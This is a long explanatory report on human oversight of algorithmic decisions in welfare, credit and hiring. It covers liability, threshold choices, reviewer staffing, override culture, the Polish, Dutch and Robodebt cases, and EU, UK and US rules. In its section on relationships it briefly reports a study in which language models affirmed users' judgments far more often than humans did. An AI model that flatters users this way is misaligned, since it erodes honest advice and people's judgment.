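Victims of a bad decision can also sue. In many legal systems, they must show that someone was at fault and that the fault caused their loss. In a 2026 proposal summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta argues that courts should look for the person who had control rather than the person who signed the decision.

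Silva Urdaneta, who compares Spanish and French law, sets four conditions for effective control. The person must have the relevant information, understand how the system works, be able in practice to contradict it, and have the power to intervene. A doctor who signs an AI-assisted diagnosis without access to the scan fails the first condition. A border officer whose superiors expect a search after every alert fails the third, even if the rules allow the officer not to search.

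Even if oversight was poor, the victim must show that the poor oversight made a difference. This is hard when a careful reviewer might have missed the error too. Courts can sometimes use the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates people for a lost opportunity. Suppose a patient would have had a 60% chance of recovery with a prompt diagnosis, but a careless review of the AI's output cut this to 20%. If a court values the full harm at €100,000, it could award €40,000 for the lost 40 percentage points.

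Under the proposal, when the reviewer lacked control, the court has to ask who controlled the conditions that mattered, and liability doesn't pass automatically to the deployer or the provider. For example, a hospital that gave its doctors 30 seconds per scan controlled the time, while a provider that hid a known weakness in the software controlled the information. This is fairer than blaming whoever signed off, and it gives organisations a reason to let reviewers do their job properly. But it could leave a victim without compensation if control was divided among so many parties that no one's fault can be proved. Product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of fault, may cover some of these cases. Duties under the EU's AI Act may also help a court decide how much care to expect, though Silva Urdaneta doesn't think that breaching them should create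 liability by itself.

Any such test needs evidence of what happened, and the organisation that has to explain the decision may not have it. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis by Piernot and the lawyer Ana Jankov, describes decisions that pass through a chain of companies. A lender may use one firm's software, which runs on another firm's language model and a third firm's servers. The lender's logs often record the AI service's inputs and outputs, but may omit the model's version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved and the threshold that turned a score into a refusal. Providers also update their models, so the lender may be unable to reproduce a decision it made a few months earlier.

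Courts have to decide who loses when evidence is missing. If the victim always loses, organisations that keep poor records will be harder to sue than those that keep good ones. Under Robodebt, the government put the burden of proof on claimants, who had to find old payslips to disprove a calculation that nobody had explained to them.

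## What do organisations have to change?

Organisations have to decide in advance which of a machine's mistakes they consider worse, and put a named person in charge of that decision. They also have to give reviewers enough time to examine each case and make it safe for them to disagree with the machine. Most of the evidence for these changes comes from field studies and public scandals that show what happens without them.

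### Ethical choices made before the first case

Professional ethics mostly concerns single cases. Doctors, social workers and benefits officers learn to listen to the person in front of them, weigh the circumstances and justify what they did. With a machine, many ethical choices come earlier, when someone picks what it should predict, which data it should use and how high a score must be before the organisation acts. An officer can follow a professional code and never find out who made those choices or why.

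Polish employment offices show how much can happen at that stage. From 2014 to 2019 they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. The middle group could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs, while the third had access to almost none. The law required only that the help be "appropriate" to a person's "needs", and a regulation listed fifteen factors for staff to weigh. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) compared these rules with the labour ministry's internal documents.

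The software replaced the weighing with a calculation. It used 24 questions, of which eight drew on existing records and a caseworker filled in the rest during an interview. Answers earned up to eight points, and more points meant the person seemed harder to employ. The software added up the points, applied fixed coefficients and compared the results with cut-offs. Some of the scoring reflected moral views that were not in the law. For example, it counted willingness to work without a contract as a good attitude, even though Poland's Labour Code requires written contracts.

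The cut-offs mattered most. Officials adjusted the formula until 60% of people landed in the middle group and 20% in each of the other two, without any statistical analysis of what people needed. In 2015 the ministry quietly changed the split to 15–70–15, which by its own estimate would affect more than 10% of the unemployed, "hundreds of thousands of people". The underlying problem was money. Before the reform, about 90% of unemployed people belonged to groups with priority for help, but in 2011 fewer than 13% got any. Parliament never debated the quota because the ministry didn't mention it.

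A caseworker could therefore think hard about which group suited someone, but the formula kept the size of each group roughly constant. Ministry officials and selected employment office staff made most of the decisions that belonged to politicians, and a statistician joined late to tune the formula to the proportions they wanted. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur had expected to find that programmers or statisticians had taken over those decisions. Some participants saw the algorithm as a way around a law they disliked but couldn't change.

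### Choosing a fraud threshold

Setting a fraud threshold involves the same kind of choice. In an invented example, a council receives 100,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them fraudulent. Its software scores each claim from 0 to 100, and the council accuses everyone whose claim reaches the threshold. The scores rank claims by risk and are not probabilities.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest claimants accused |
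|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 600 | 1,400 | 490 |
| 70 | 1,200 | 800 | 2,940 |
| 50 | 1,600 | 400 | 9,800 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 catches 600 more frauds but adds 2,450 false accusations, about four for each extra fraud caught. Lowering it again to 50 catches another 400 frauds but adds 6,860 false accusations, about 17 for each. Someone who would accept ten false accusations to catch one more fraud should choose 70, while someone who would accept only two should choose 90.

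An organisation can easily make this choice without noticing. A data team that wants the fewest total errors would choose 90, which produces 1,890 errors, compared with 3,740 at 70 and 10,200 at 50. This treats a false accusation and a missed fraud as equally bad. A manager whose staff can handle about 4,000 fraud cases a year would choose 70, which produces 4,140 cases, so the number of honest people the council accuses would depend on its staffing budget.

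Choosing the data also requires ethical judgment. Amsterdam's model for welfare applications used 15 features to suggest whom to investigate, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. None explicitly referred to gender or racial background, but the designers knew that some could act as proxies for such characteristics, so someone had to decide how much of that was acceptable.

The obvious remedy is to make a named manager responsible for each of these choices. Before the system starts, that manager would sign a short statement of the threshold, the number of each kind of mistake the council expects, why it accepts that trade-off and when it will reconsider. The manager should be someone who runs the service rather than someone who builds the model, because the question is how to treat claimants. They also need the power to change the threshold, even if that means asking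 for more staff. A further safeguard, which computer scientists proposed in the early 1990s, is to link each rule in the software to the legal provision it implements, which would have been impossible for Poland's 60% quota because no such provision existed.

### How many reviewers does it take?

Once the threshold is set, the organisation has to pay for the human judgment it promises. Suppose a machine makes 4,000 decisions a day and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing them all takes 400 hours, which requires 67 reviewers working six hours each. With ten reviewers, the organisation could still say that a person reviews every decision, but each review would last only 54 seconds.

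Six minutes may be too few for a difficult decision. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each report, with a range of 1 to 40. At that average, 4,000 outputs a day would take 135 reviewers, or 405 if they worked in teams of three. In Nesta's *Human vs Machine*, London social workers who take calls about children's welfare said they had to process 10 to 15 cases a day. At 15 a day, the same workload would need 267 people. Child protection decisions are harder than most benefit claims, but hard cases are the ones for which organisations say they want human judgment.

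An organisation that can afford only ten reviewers could have them spend six minutes on each of 600 cases a day. It would then have to choose those 600 carefully and admit that the other 3,400 decisions are automated. It could also have reviewers check a sample, though this does more to test the system than to protect the people outside the sample.

Escalation needs staff too. If reviewers pass 5% of the 4,000 cases to a senior colleague who spends half an hour on each, the organisation needs another 17 people. Without them, reviewers who are told to ask a supervisor when in doubt will face a queue and learn to stop asking.

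### Making it safe to disagree

Polish caseworkers made the final decision on which group to put a person in, yet they overrode fewer than 4% of the algorithm's classifications. They had to justify a decision only if it differed from the algorithm's. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection regulator for EU institutions, the caseworkers also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

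*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) records a similar worry about Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. Its entry in a public register of algorithms stresses that the caseworker decides. But a participant from a civil-society group pointed out that the register can't show caseworkers' working conditions. They might be short of time, and they might have to write a justification for quality assurance staff whenever they disagree with Avola. This is one person's concern rather than a measurement, but an agency could easily check it by comparing how long caseworkers take to agree with Avola and to disagree with it.

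The EDPS says reviewers can use their authority only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system. A "just culture" like aviation's could protect them. Targets also affect how carefully staff review decisions. According to the EDPS, staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme passed debt notices without proper review because management rewarded volume. Professionals in the Commission's hiring and lending study also put their company's interests before fairness. Telling staff to "use your judgment" therefore won't achieve much while their targets reward something else.

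Even a generous-sounding limit on overrides can make caseworkers leave bad decisions alone. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides for a period. Suppose there are two cases left and one override, and the benefit of overriding each case is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Saving the override for the second case has an expected benefit of 5. The caseworker should therefore override the first case only if the benefit is more than 5, and let the decision stand if the benefit is 4. An informal sense that "too many" overrides look bad could have the same effect.

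Sometimes the service itself limits officers' ability to override a decision. The same paper inferred a standard assignment rule from the records of homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from this rule to assign a type of help more often when people had recently left that type of help and freed places. A low override rate may therefore mean only that officers had nothing better to offer.

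### What to record

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses override rates, or how often reviewers reject recommendations, to judge whether oversight in six American welfare systems is only nominal. The EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, where police followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. Like Wagner's signs of rubber-stamping, these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the machine was right.

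Staff can also disagree with an algorithm in ways that don't appear in the records. Some Polish caseworkers changed the answers they entered so that the algorithm would put people in the group the caseworkers wanted, which made these cases look like agreement. This may have helped the people concerned, but it left false information in their files and would have misled anyone who later used the data to improve the algorithm.

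A useful record would include changes to a person's data after the score appeared, the officer's reasons and what eventually happened. The person responsible for the score's threshold should read it. If officers keep overriding the score for people who have recently fled a violent partner, the council should change how the system treats such claims, so that the next claimant's outcome doesn't depend on whether her officer happens to notice the problem.

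### When advice should count as automation

Where staff rely heavily on a system's advice, the EDPS recommends that the deployer presume the decision is automated and treat the system as if it were operating on its own. Many organisations instead assume that they don't make automated decisions as long as a person signs each one. The EDPS says in its report that it isn't interpreting the law, so its recommendation is advice on running a system safely rather than a legal test.

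One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to classify suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but observers worried that they relied on the tool too much. Under the presumption, the police would have to test the tool's accuracy and fairness as though no officer would catch its mistakes, so they couldn't use officers' checks to justify a weak model.

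It is hard to know when reliance is "heavy", but an organisation could find out by hiding the advice in a random share of cases. Suppose officers reach the same conclusion as the machine in 80% of cases when they can't see its advice, and in 95% when they can. The advice must then be changing at least 15% of their decisions, though this doesn't show whether the decisions improve. The presumption still allows reliance on a good system, but the organisation can't count the reviewer as a safeguard without evidence.

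The EDPS also wants regular outside audits that cover the people as well as the software, including their training, the time they have and whether managers welcome disagreement. For critical decisions, it suggests that two people review the case. They can work one after the other, so the second can question the first, or separately, so the first opinion doesn't influence the second. Two reviewers double the staffing bill, so the 67 would become 134. Reviewers can't fix a system that is unlawful or scientifically unsound, and the EDPS says organisations should not use such a system at all.

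### What happens in real offices

Staff in Douglas County mostly ignored a machine's scores, although the Polish figures suggest that staff defer to machines. The county's tool scored each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. Eiermann and colleagues analysed teams' discussions of 207 reports. The county had randomly selected some teams to see the score, which they did only after discussing the case and reaching a view. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no statistically significant association between scores and decisions.

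Caseworkers took the score as confirmation when it matched their view and found it useless when it was in the middle of the scale. When it contradicted them, they usually explained it away, once defending a decision not to investigate despite a score of 19. Some of their reasons were good. The tool used past records and couldn't take account of an injury described in the new report or the trustworthiness of witnesses. Others rested on misunderstandings. Caseworkers thought a parent's criminal record raised the score, but the model didn't use criminal records. They had all received three hours of mandatory training, though some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

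The trial covered one county, and the caseworkers knew they were on camera. It began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, so it also predates today's AI. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, reports broadly similar findings. The first randomised field trial of a decision aid in criminal justice (sample size 1,891) found no effect, and another study found that automated recommendations lost influence over time.

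So an organisation can't assume that its staff will defer to the machine, or that they won't. In Poland, disagreeing took extra work and could annoy a manager, whereas in Douglas County a team formed its own view first and didn't have to act on the score. The two cases differ in many other ways, but they fit the claim in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that oversight is a problem of organisational design before it is one of interface design. The legal scholar Melanie Fink, whose work Leiden University (2026) summarises, similarly looks at whether overseers have authority, understand the system and work in a suitable environment.

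Training has to deal with both kinds of mistake. The EDPS recommends teaching staff how the system works, showing them cases where it failed and telling them which errors to watch for most closely. If there is no single right answer, staff also need criteria for a good decision. Douglas County's experience suggests adding a short test of whether caseworkers can list what goes into a score, because those who can't won't be able to tell what it leaves out.

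### Humans around the loop

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the interaction between one person and one machine, which is the focus of most advice. Professionals develop their expertise by working with others, so Banks wants organisations to look after three sets of relationships: among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect.

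A machine can weaken the first of these, because an officer who has a precise-looking score or a fluent answer from a language model has less reason to ask a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. A colleague who says "I think you're being unfair to her" may be more useful, though less pleasant to consult.

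Professionals can help developers choose and correct data, and explain what a number means in practice. But collaboration between staff and developers can also build shared prejudices into a system if nobody speaks for the people it sorts. Polish employment offices helped design their algorithm, and some of their representatives wanted it to screen out people they thought had registered only for health insurance.

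Banks argues for this account without testing it, but evidence from Douglas County gives it some support. Caseworkers there questioned the score together, using what they knew about local services and families. It is impossible to tell how much of their independence came from working as a group and how much from discussing the case before they saw the score, and their independence doesn't show that they were right.

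An organisation that wants to try the idea could set aside an hour a week for officers to discuss difficult cases, with a developer joining them once a month. For the 67 reviewers, this would take 67 of their 2,010 weekly working hours, or about 3%. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on welfare automation in eight European countries, found that new systems often change caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities, so managers would need to schedule the meetings before other work fills the time.

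AI agents make human oversight harder. Data & Society (2026) studied how researchers in a computational biology laboratory oversaw agents, which make their own plans for pursuing a goal and then carry them out. Either the plan or its execution can depart from what the user wanted, and a small mistake can spread quickly across connected systems. The study describes three ways to oversee agents: steering them, monitoring them as they work and reconstructing afterwards what they did. An organisation that has chosen its goals and thresholds carefully would still need staff to do all three, because an agent makes some of its choices after the work begins.

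### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud (DutchNews.nl, 2024). The entire government resigned over the affair in January 2021 (DutchNews.nl, *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal*, 2021). The law, the tax authority's management and its risk model caused different kinds of damage, although the affair is often called an algorithm scandal.

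Under an "all or nothing" approach to the law, parents who had made a small error could have to repay their whole allowance. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The state pays €9,000 and the parents must pay €1,000, but they pay only €900. The missing €100 is 1% of the costs, so a proportionate rule might reclaim 1% of the allowance, which is €90. The all-or-nothing approach reclaims €9,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, kept approving this approach even after its disastrous results were known, and apologised in 2021.

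Management determined how the authority treated people. From 2012, the authority regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or not paid their full share, according to NL Times (2020). It stopped their allowances without giving reasons and treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion. Public anger over a case of benefit fraud by Bulgarians had encouraged this aggressive attitude.

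The risk model helped determine who came under suspicion. Amnesty International (2021) says the authority adopted it in 2013 to identify applicants who were supposedly more likely to submit inaccurate information. The model included self-learning elements, so its profile of a risky parent could change without anyone deciding to change it.

The harsh treatment began before the model, so the model can't have caused it. A perfectly fair model would have spread the suspicion more evenly, but a family it selected for a €100 mistake could still have faced a bill for €9,000. Under a proportionate law, a biased model would still have discriminated, but it would have ruined far fewer people. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the Dutch House of Representatives' 2024 inquiry report, concluded that wrong choices in making and carrying out legislation laid the basis for much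 of the misery. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), the inquiry blamed all three branches of government.

The three causes also made each other worse. The harm of wrongly selecting a family depends on the penalty that follows, so a threshold that is reasonable when a mistake costs €90 may be indefensible when it costs €9,000. Whoever sets the threshold needs to know the penalty and reconsider the threshold if the penalty changes.

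Parents could have told the authority much earlier that something was wrong. The EDPS recommends giving people simple ways to appeal and report errors, looking for patterns in what they say, and telling them what changed as a result. But feedback can reveal only some of a system's errors, so organisations should not take a lack of complaints as proof that it works. If only one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, 30 successful appeals suggest about 300 mistakes. People who don't know why they lost their money are especially unlikely to appeal, and people whose fraud the system missed won't report the error.

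### Ethics boards and standards

An ethics board can bring in people who don't depend on the system's success, but it needs the power to change how the organisation uses the system. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group with no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements.

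Standards are meant to make ethical work routine. IEEE 7000, published by an international engineering association in 2021, gives designers a process for identifying the values of people affected by a system and turning those values into requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Organisations can be certified as complying with ISO/IEC 42001.

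Neither standard limits how many honest people a council may accuse to catch one more fraud, so in principle a council could follow both with its threshold at 50 or at 90. The standards would probably help by creating a record of who chose the threshold and why, which Poland's ministry kept from the public. The ministry released the details of its formula only after a court ruled that they were public information. But an organisation that wants to hide a choice is unlikely to document it well for a voluntary standard.

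*Navigating the Nexus of ethical standards and moral values* (Hammerschmidt, 2025) reviews theories of how standards relate to individual conscience. Standards give people a common basis but can fail in complicated situations. Personal values adapt better but differ between people, and the review recommends combining the two. Because it studies theory, it doesn't measure whether organisations that adopt a standard treat people better.

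In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Hirvonen and Westerling favour mandatory quality management for automated decisions in public administration. Quality management suits problems that appear only across many cases, such as a quota or a bias against people with two nationalities. But it can make an unjust process run more smoothly. The Dutch authority could have scored well if it had measured quality by how consistently it applied the all-or-nothing approach.

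The EDPS report describes Johann Laux's proposal for safeguards that assume overseers may be biased or self-interested. Organisations would have to justify each system in writing, rotate its overseers, share decisions among several of them and disclose whether the oversight is genuine. Affected people could challenge it in court. Laux claims only that these measures would provide a basis for local arrangements, not that they would make a system safe.

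To judge the effect of any of these measures, an organisation would have to count wrongful refusals before and after adopting it, and preferably compare the change with that at a similar organisation that didn't adopt it. A certificate shows only that an auditor found the required processes in place. A good first figure for an ethics board to publish is the number of systems it has changed or stopped.

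## What do governments require today?

Governments mostly require a person either to be available when a machine decides alone or to oversee the machine. The rules in force specify little about how well that person has to judge. The most detailed requirements for human oversight, in the EU's AI Act, don't apply until December 2027.

The rules also differ in how much of the decision a machine has to make before they apply. If a law covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, regulators have to decide how much a person must contribute before the law no longer applies. The table compares six national or EU-wide rules.

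| Rule | What it asks of the human | Who carries the duty | Status in December 2026 | What an affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Step in on request when a machine decides alone | Whoever makes the decision, sometimes including a scoring agency | In force since 2018 | Get human intervention, give their view, contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand and monitor a high-risk system, and override it if necessary | Provider and deployer | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Get an explanation |
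| UK data protection law, Articles 22A–22D | Take a meaningful part, or step in on request | The organisation that decides | In force since February 2026 | Get information and human intervention, comment, contest the decision |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Oversee "high-impact" uses | Federal agencies | Issued April 2025, with a year to comply | Get human review and, where appropriate, appeal |
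| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Make the final decision if the impact is high | Federal departments | In force since 2019 | Get an explanation and use existing appeals |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Supervise "high-impact" AI | Companies that develop AI or offer services with it | In force since January 2026, with fines deferred for at least a year | Use separate rights under privacy law |

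### EU data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can automate such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Britain used the same wording until this year, as its data protection regulator, the ICO, shows in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*.

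In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice had to settle which company makes the decision when one produces a score and the other uses it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a woman was to repay, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that the lender had made the decision.

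The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Without this ruling, SCHUFA could have denied making any decision, and the bank could have said it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A bank employee's signature is therefore not enough to avoid Article 22. The EDPS similarly advises presuming that a decision is automated where staff rely heavily on a system. But the Court gave no figure for how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

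A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. Such an account helps people contest the real reason for a refusal rather than one that merely sounds plausible. If a company claims the details are trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the customer's right to know.

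### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act covers systems that only advise as well as those that decide. Its high-risk uses include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny people a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their human-machine interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

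Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

These two articles address many of the problems that experiments have found, but they regulate the conditions for oversight more than its results. A provider can make overseers aware of automation bias without reducing it much. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case, so regulators will have to decide whether a well-trained officer with one minute for each file has the "necessary support".

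The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

Existing systems may remain exempt for longer. Suppose a bank introduces a credit model in November 2027 and a rival introduces a similar one in January 2028. The rival must comply at once, while the first bank's model is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. Copies of the first bank's model sold later are also exempt. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

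The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Deployers may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, where this is necessary to detect and correct bias, but the amendment doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

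In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Someone who supports the demands could object instead that people will go without the protection for at least another 16 months.

### One loan refusal under two EU laws

In an invented case, Marta, a self-employed courier in Germany, applies for a €12,000 loan to buy a van. A credit agency's software gives her a low score, partly because she has moved three times in two years. She moved to get away from a violent partner, but the software has no record of this. A loan officer looks at the score and her accounts, then refuses the loan without asking about the moves.

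If the bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, Marta's score itself counts as an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling, and the agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 to produce it. If the exception is contract or consent, she can ask for human intervention, explain why she moved and contest the result.

Now suppose the bank lends to 40% of applicants with low scores. Its officers evidently do more than follow the score, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply. Marta can still see her data and correct mistakes in it, but the record of her moves is accurate. She has fewer rights because a person considered her application, even though that person missed what mattered most.

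The AI Act is meant for this kind of case, because it regulates the oversight of systems that advise people. But the officer doesn't yet have to meet its requirements for training and authority, and if the bank's system is already in use, those requirements may not apply even in 2028. The amendment didn't postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether Marta can use it now.

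Part of the gap will remain after 2027. Article 86 would entitle her to learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision, but it would not require anyone to reconsider the decision. Article 22 lets her contest a decision only if a machine effectively made it. Neither article would let her contest a refusal by a person who took the machine's advice and judged badly.

Marta would be better off if she had wanted a loan for a family car. Under the EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask for a human review whenever the credit check "involves" automated processing, even if a person also took part. The directive doesn't protect people who borrow for their business.

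### What counts as meaningful involvement in Britain

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

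This saves reviewers' time for people who object, but any mistake that nobody contests will stand.

The safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft, the person should:

- review the decision at a point when they can still change it,
- have the discretion and authority to change it,
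- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A person should be meaningfully involved in every decision, so spot checks aren't enough, and neither is designing the system. If a council carefully works out its officers' priorities and builds them into software that then decides alone, the law still treats the decisions as automated. In one of the ICO's examples, an HR manager who reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved.

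In its draft, the ICO takes the view that a system isn't making a decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as one listing the payment cards a shop accepts. A lender that rejects everyone below a fixed income might therefore argue that its software doesn't decide anything, although a fixed rule can treat an unusual applicant as badly as a complicated model can.

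Under the draft, the DWP's automatic approvals of benefit advances also look like automated decisions, because the ICO lists both approving and refusing a benefit among decisions with legal effect. However, people who got their money have little reason to contest the approvals.

Many employers don't realise that the rules cover them. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO concluded that many employers that automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions. The ICO chose whom to speak to, so its findings don't show how common the problem is.

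The ICO's interpretation isn't final. On 13 November 2026, its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice will follow, and Arnold & Porter expects in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) that courts will have to take it into account. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define what is or isn't meaningful involvement, so a future government could decide whether a quick click is enough.

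Different tests apply to the police and the intelligence services. Police can skip the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an analyst could have intervened but never looked at it.

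### Officials who take a machine's advice

Britain's new rules don't protect someone whose case an official considers with a machine's help, but older duties in public law might. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, argue that an official who relies too heavily on a machine could act unlawfully in several ways. An official who follows a score without reflection may "fetter" their discretion, which means giving up a choice that the law tells them to make. One who looks only at the score may ignore relevant considerations, and may also breach the duty of inquiry, which requires officials to take reasonable steps to learn the facts before they decide.

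A recent British example shows what the duty of inquiry could add. The tax authority, HMRC, tried to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. The head of Britain's equality regulator told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) inquiry that in 63% of the cases HMRC identified, the claimants had not left permanently. Some might have flown out and come home overland through Ireland, or never taken their flight. An official who stopped a family's benefit because of a missing return flight, without asking where the family was, might have failed to make reasonable inquiries. The same argument applies whether the machine or the official formally made the decision.

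It applies only to public bodies, though, so it wouldn't help someone refused by a private bank. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote, courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias. A claimant would also have to show that the official relied too much on the machine, and a court can't assume this just because there was a score on the screen. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments, with 2,854 participants in total, in which people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert.

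Getting the evidence may be difficult. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, explains in *AI and Public Law* (2025) that judges in these cases usually examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. They rarely hear experts in person or order public bodies to disclose documents. Sales thinks courts may have to become more willing to hear experts and look at code, which would make cases slower and more expensive. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but they must give the court a full explanation of the relevant facts, and a council may struggle to do so if it doesn't understand its own software. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that an authority that can't explain where its key data came from may have trouble defending its decision.

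### Federal guidance and state laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions about people. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to a timely human review. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular use, and a later administration can replace the memorandum, as this administration replaced its predecessor's.

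Some older laws apply whether or not a machine is involved. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. An American in Marta's position could therefore get reasons without having to work out how much the officer had relied on the score.

States and cities have passed narrower rules, which ask very different things of the human.

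| Law | Decisions covered | What it asks of the human | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Health insurers' refusals on medical grounds | A qualified doctor or other health professional must decide | In force since January 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurers' refusals on medical grounds | A medical director must review each one and use independent judgment | In force since July 2026 |
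| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | Nothing, but employers need a bias audit and must notify candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Hiring, promotion and dismissal | Nothing, but employers must disclose AI use and avoid discriminatory effects | In force since January 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Loans, housing, education, jobs and health care | To avoid the rules, a reviewer must understand the output, analyse it with other information and be able to change the decision | Compliance due by January 2027 |
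| Colorado SB 26-189 | "Consequential decisions" that a tool materially influences | Provide meaningful review | Signed May 2026, due to apply from January 2027 |

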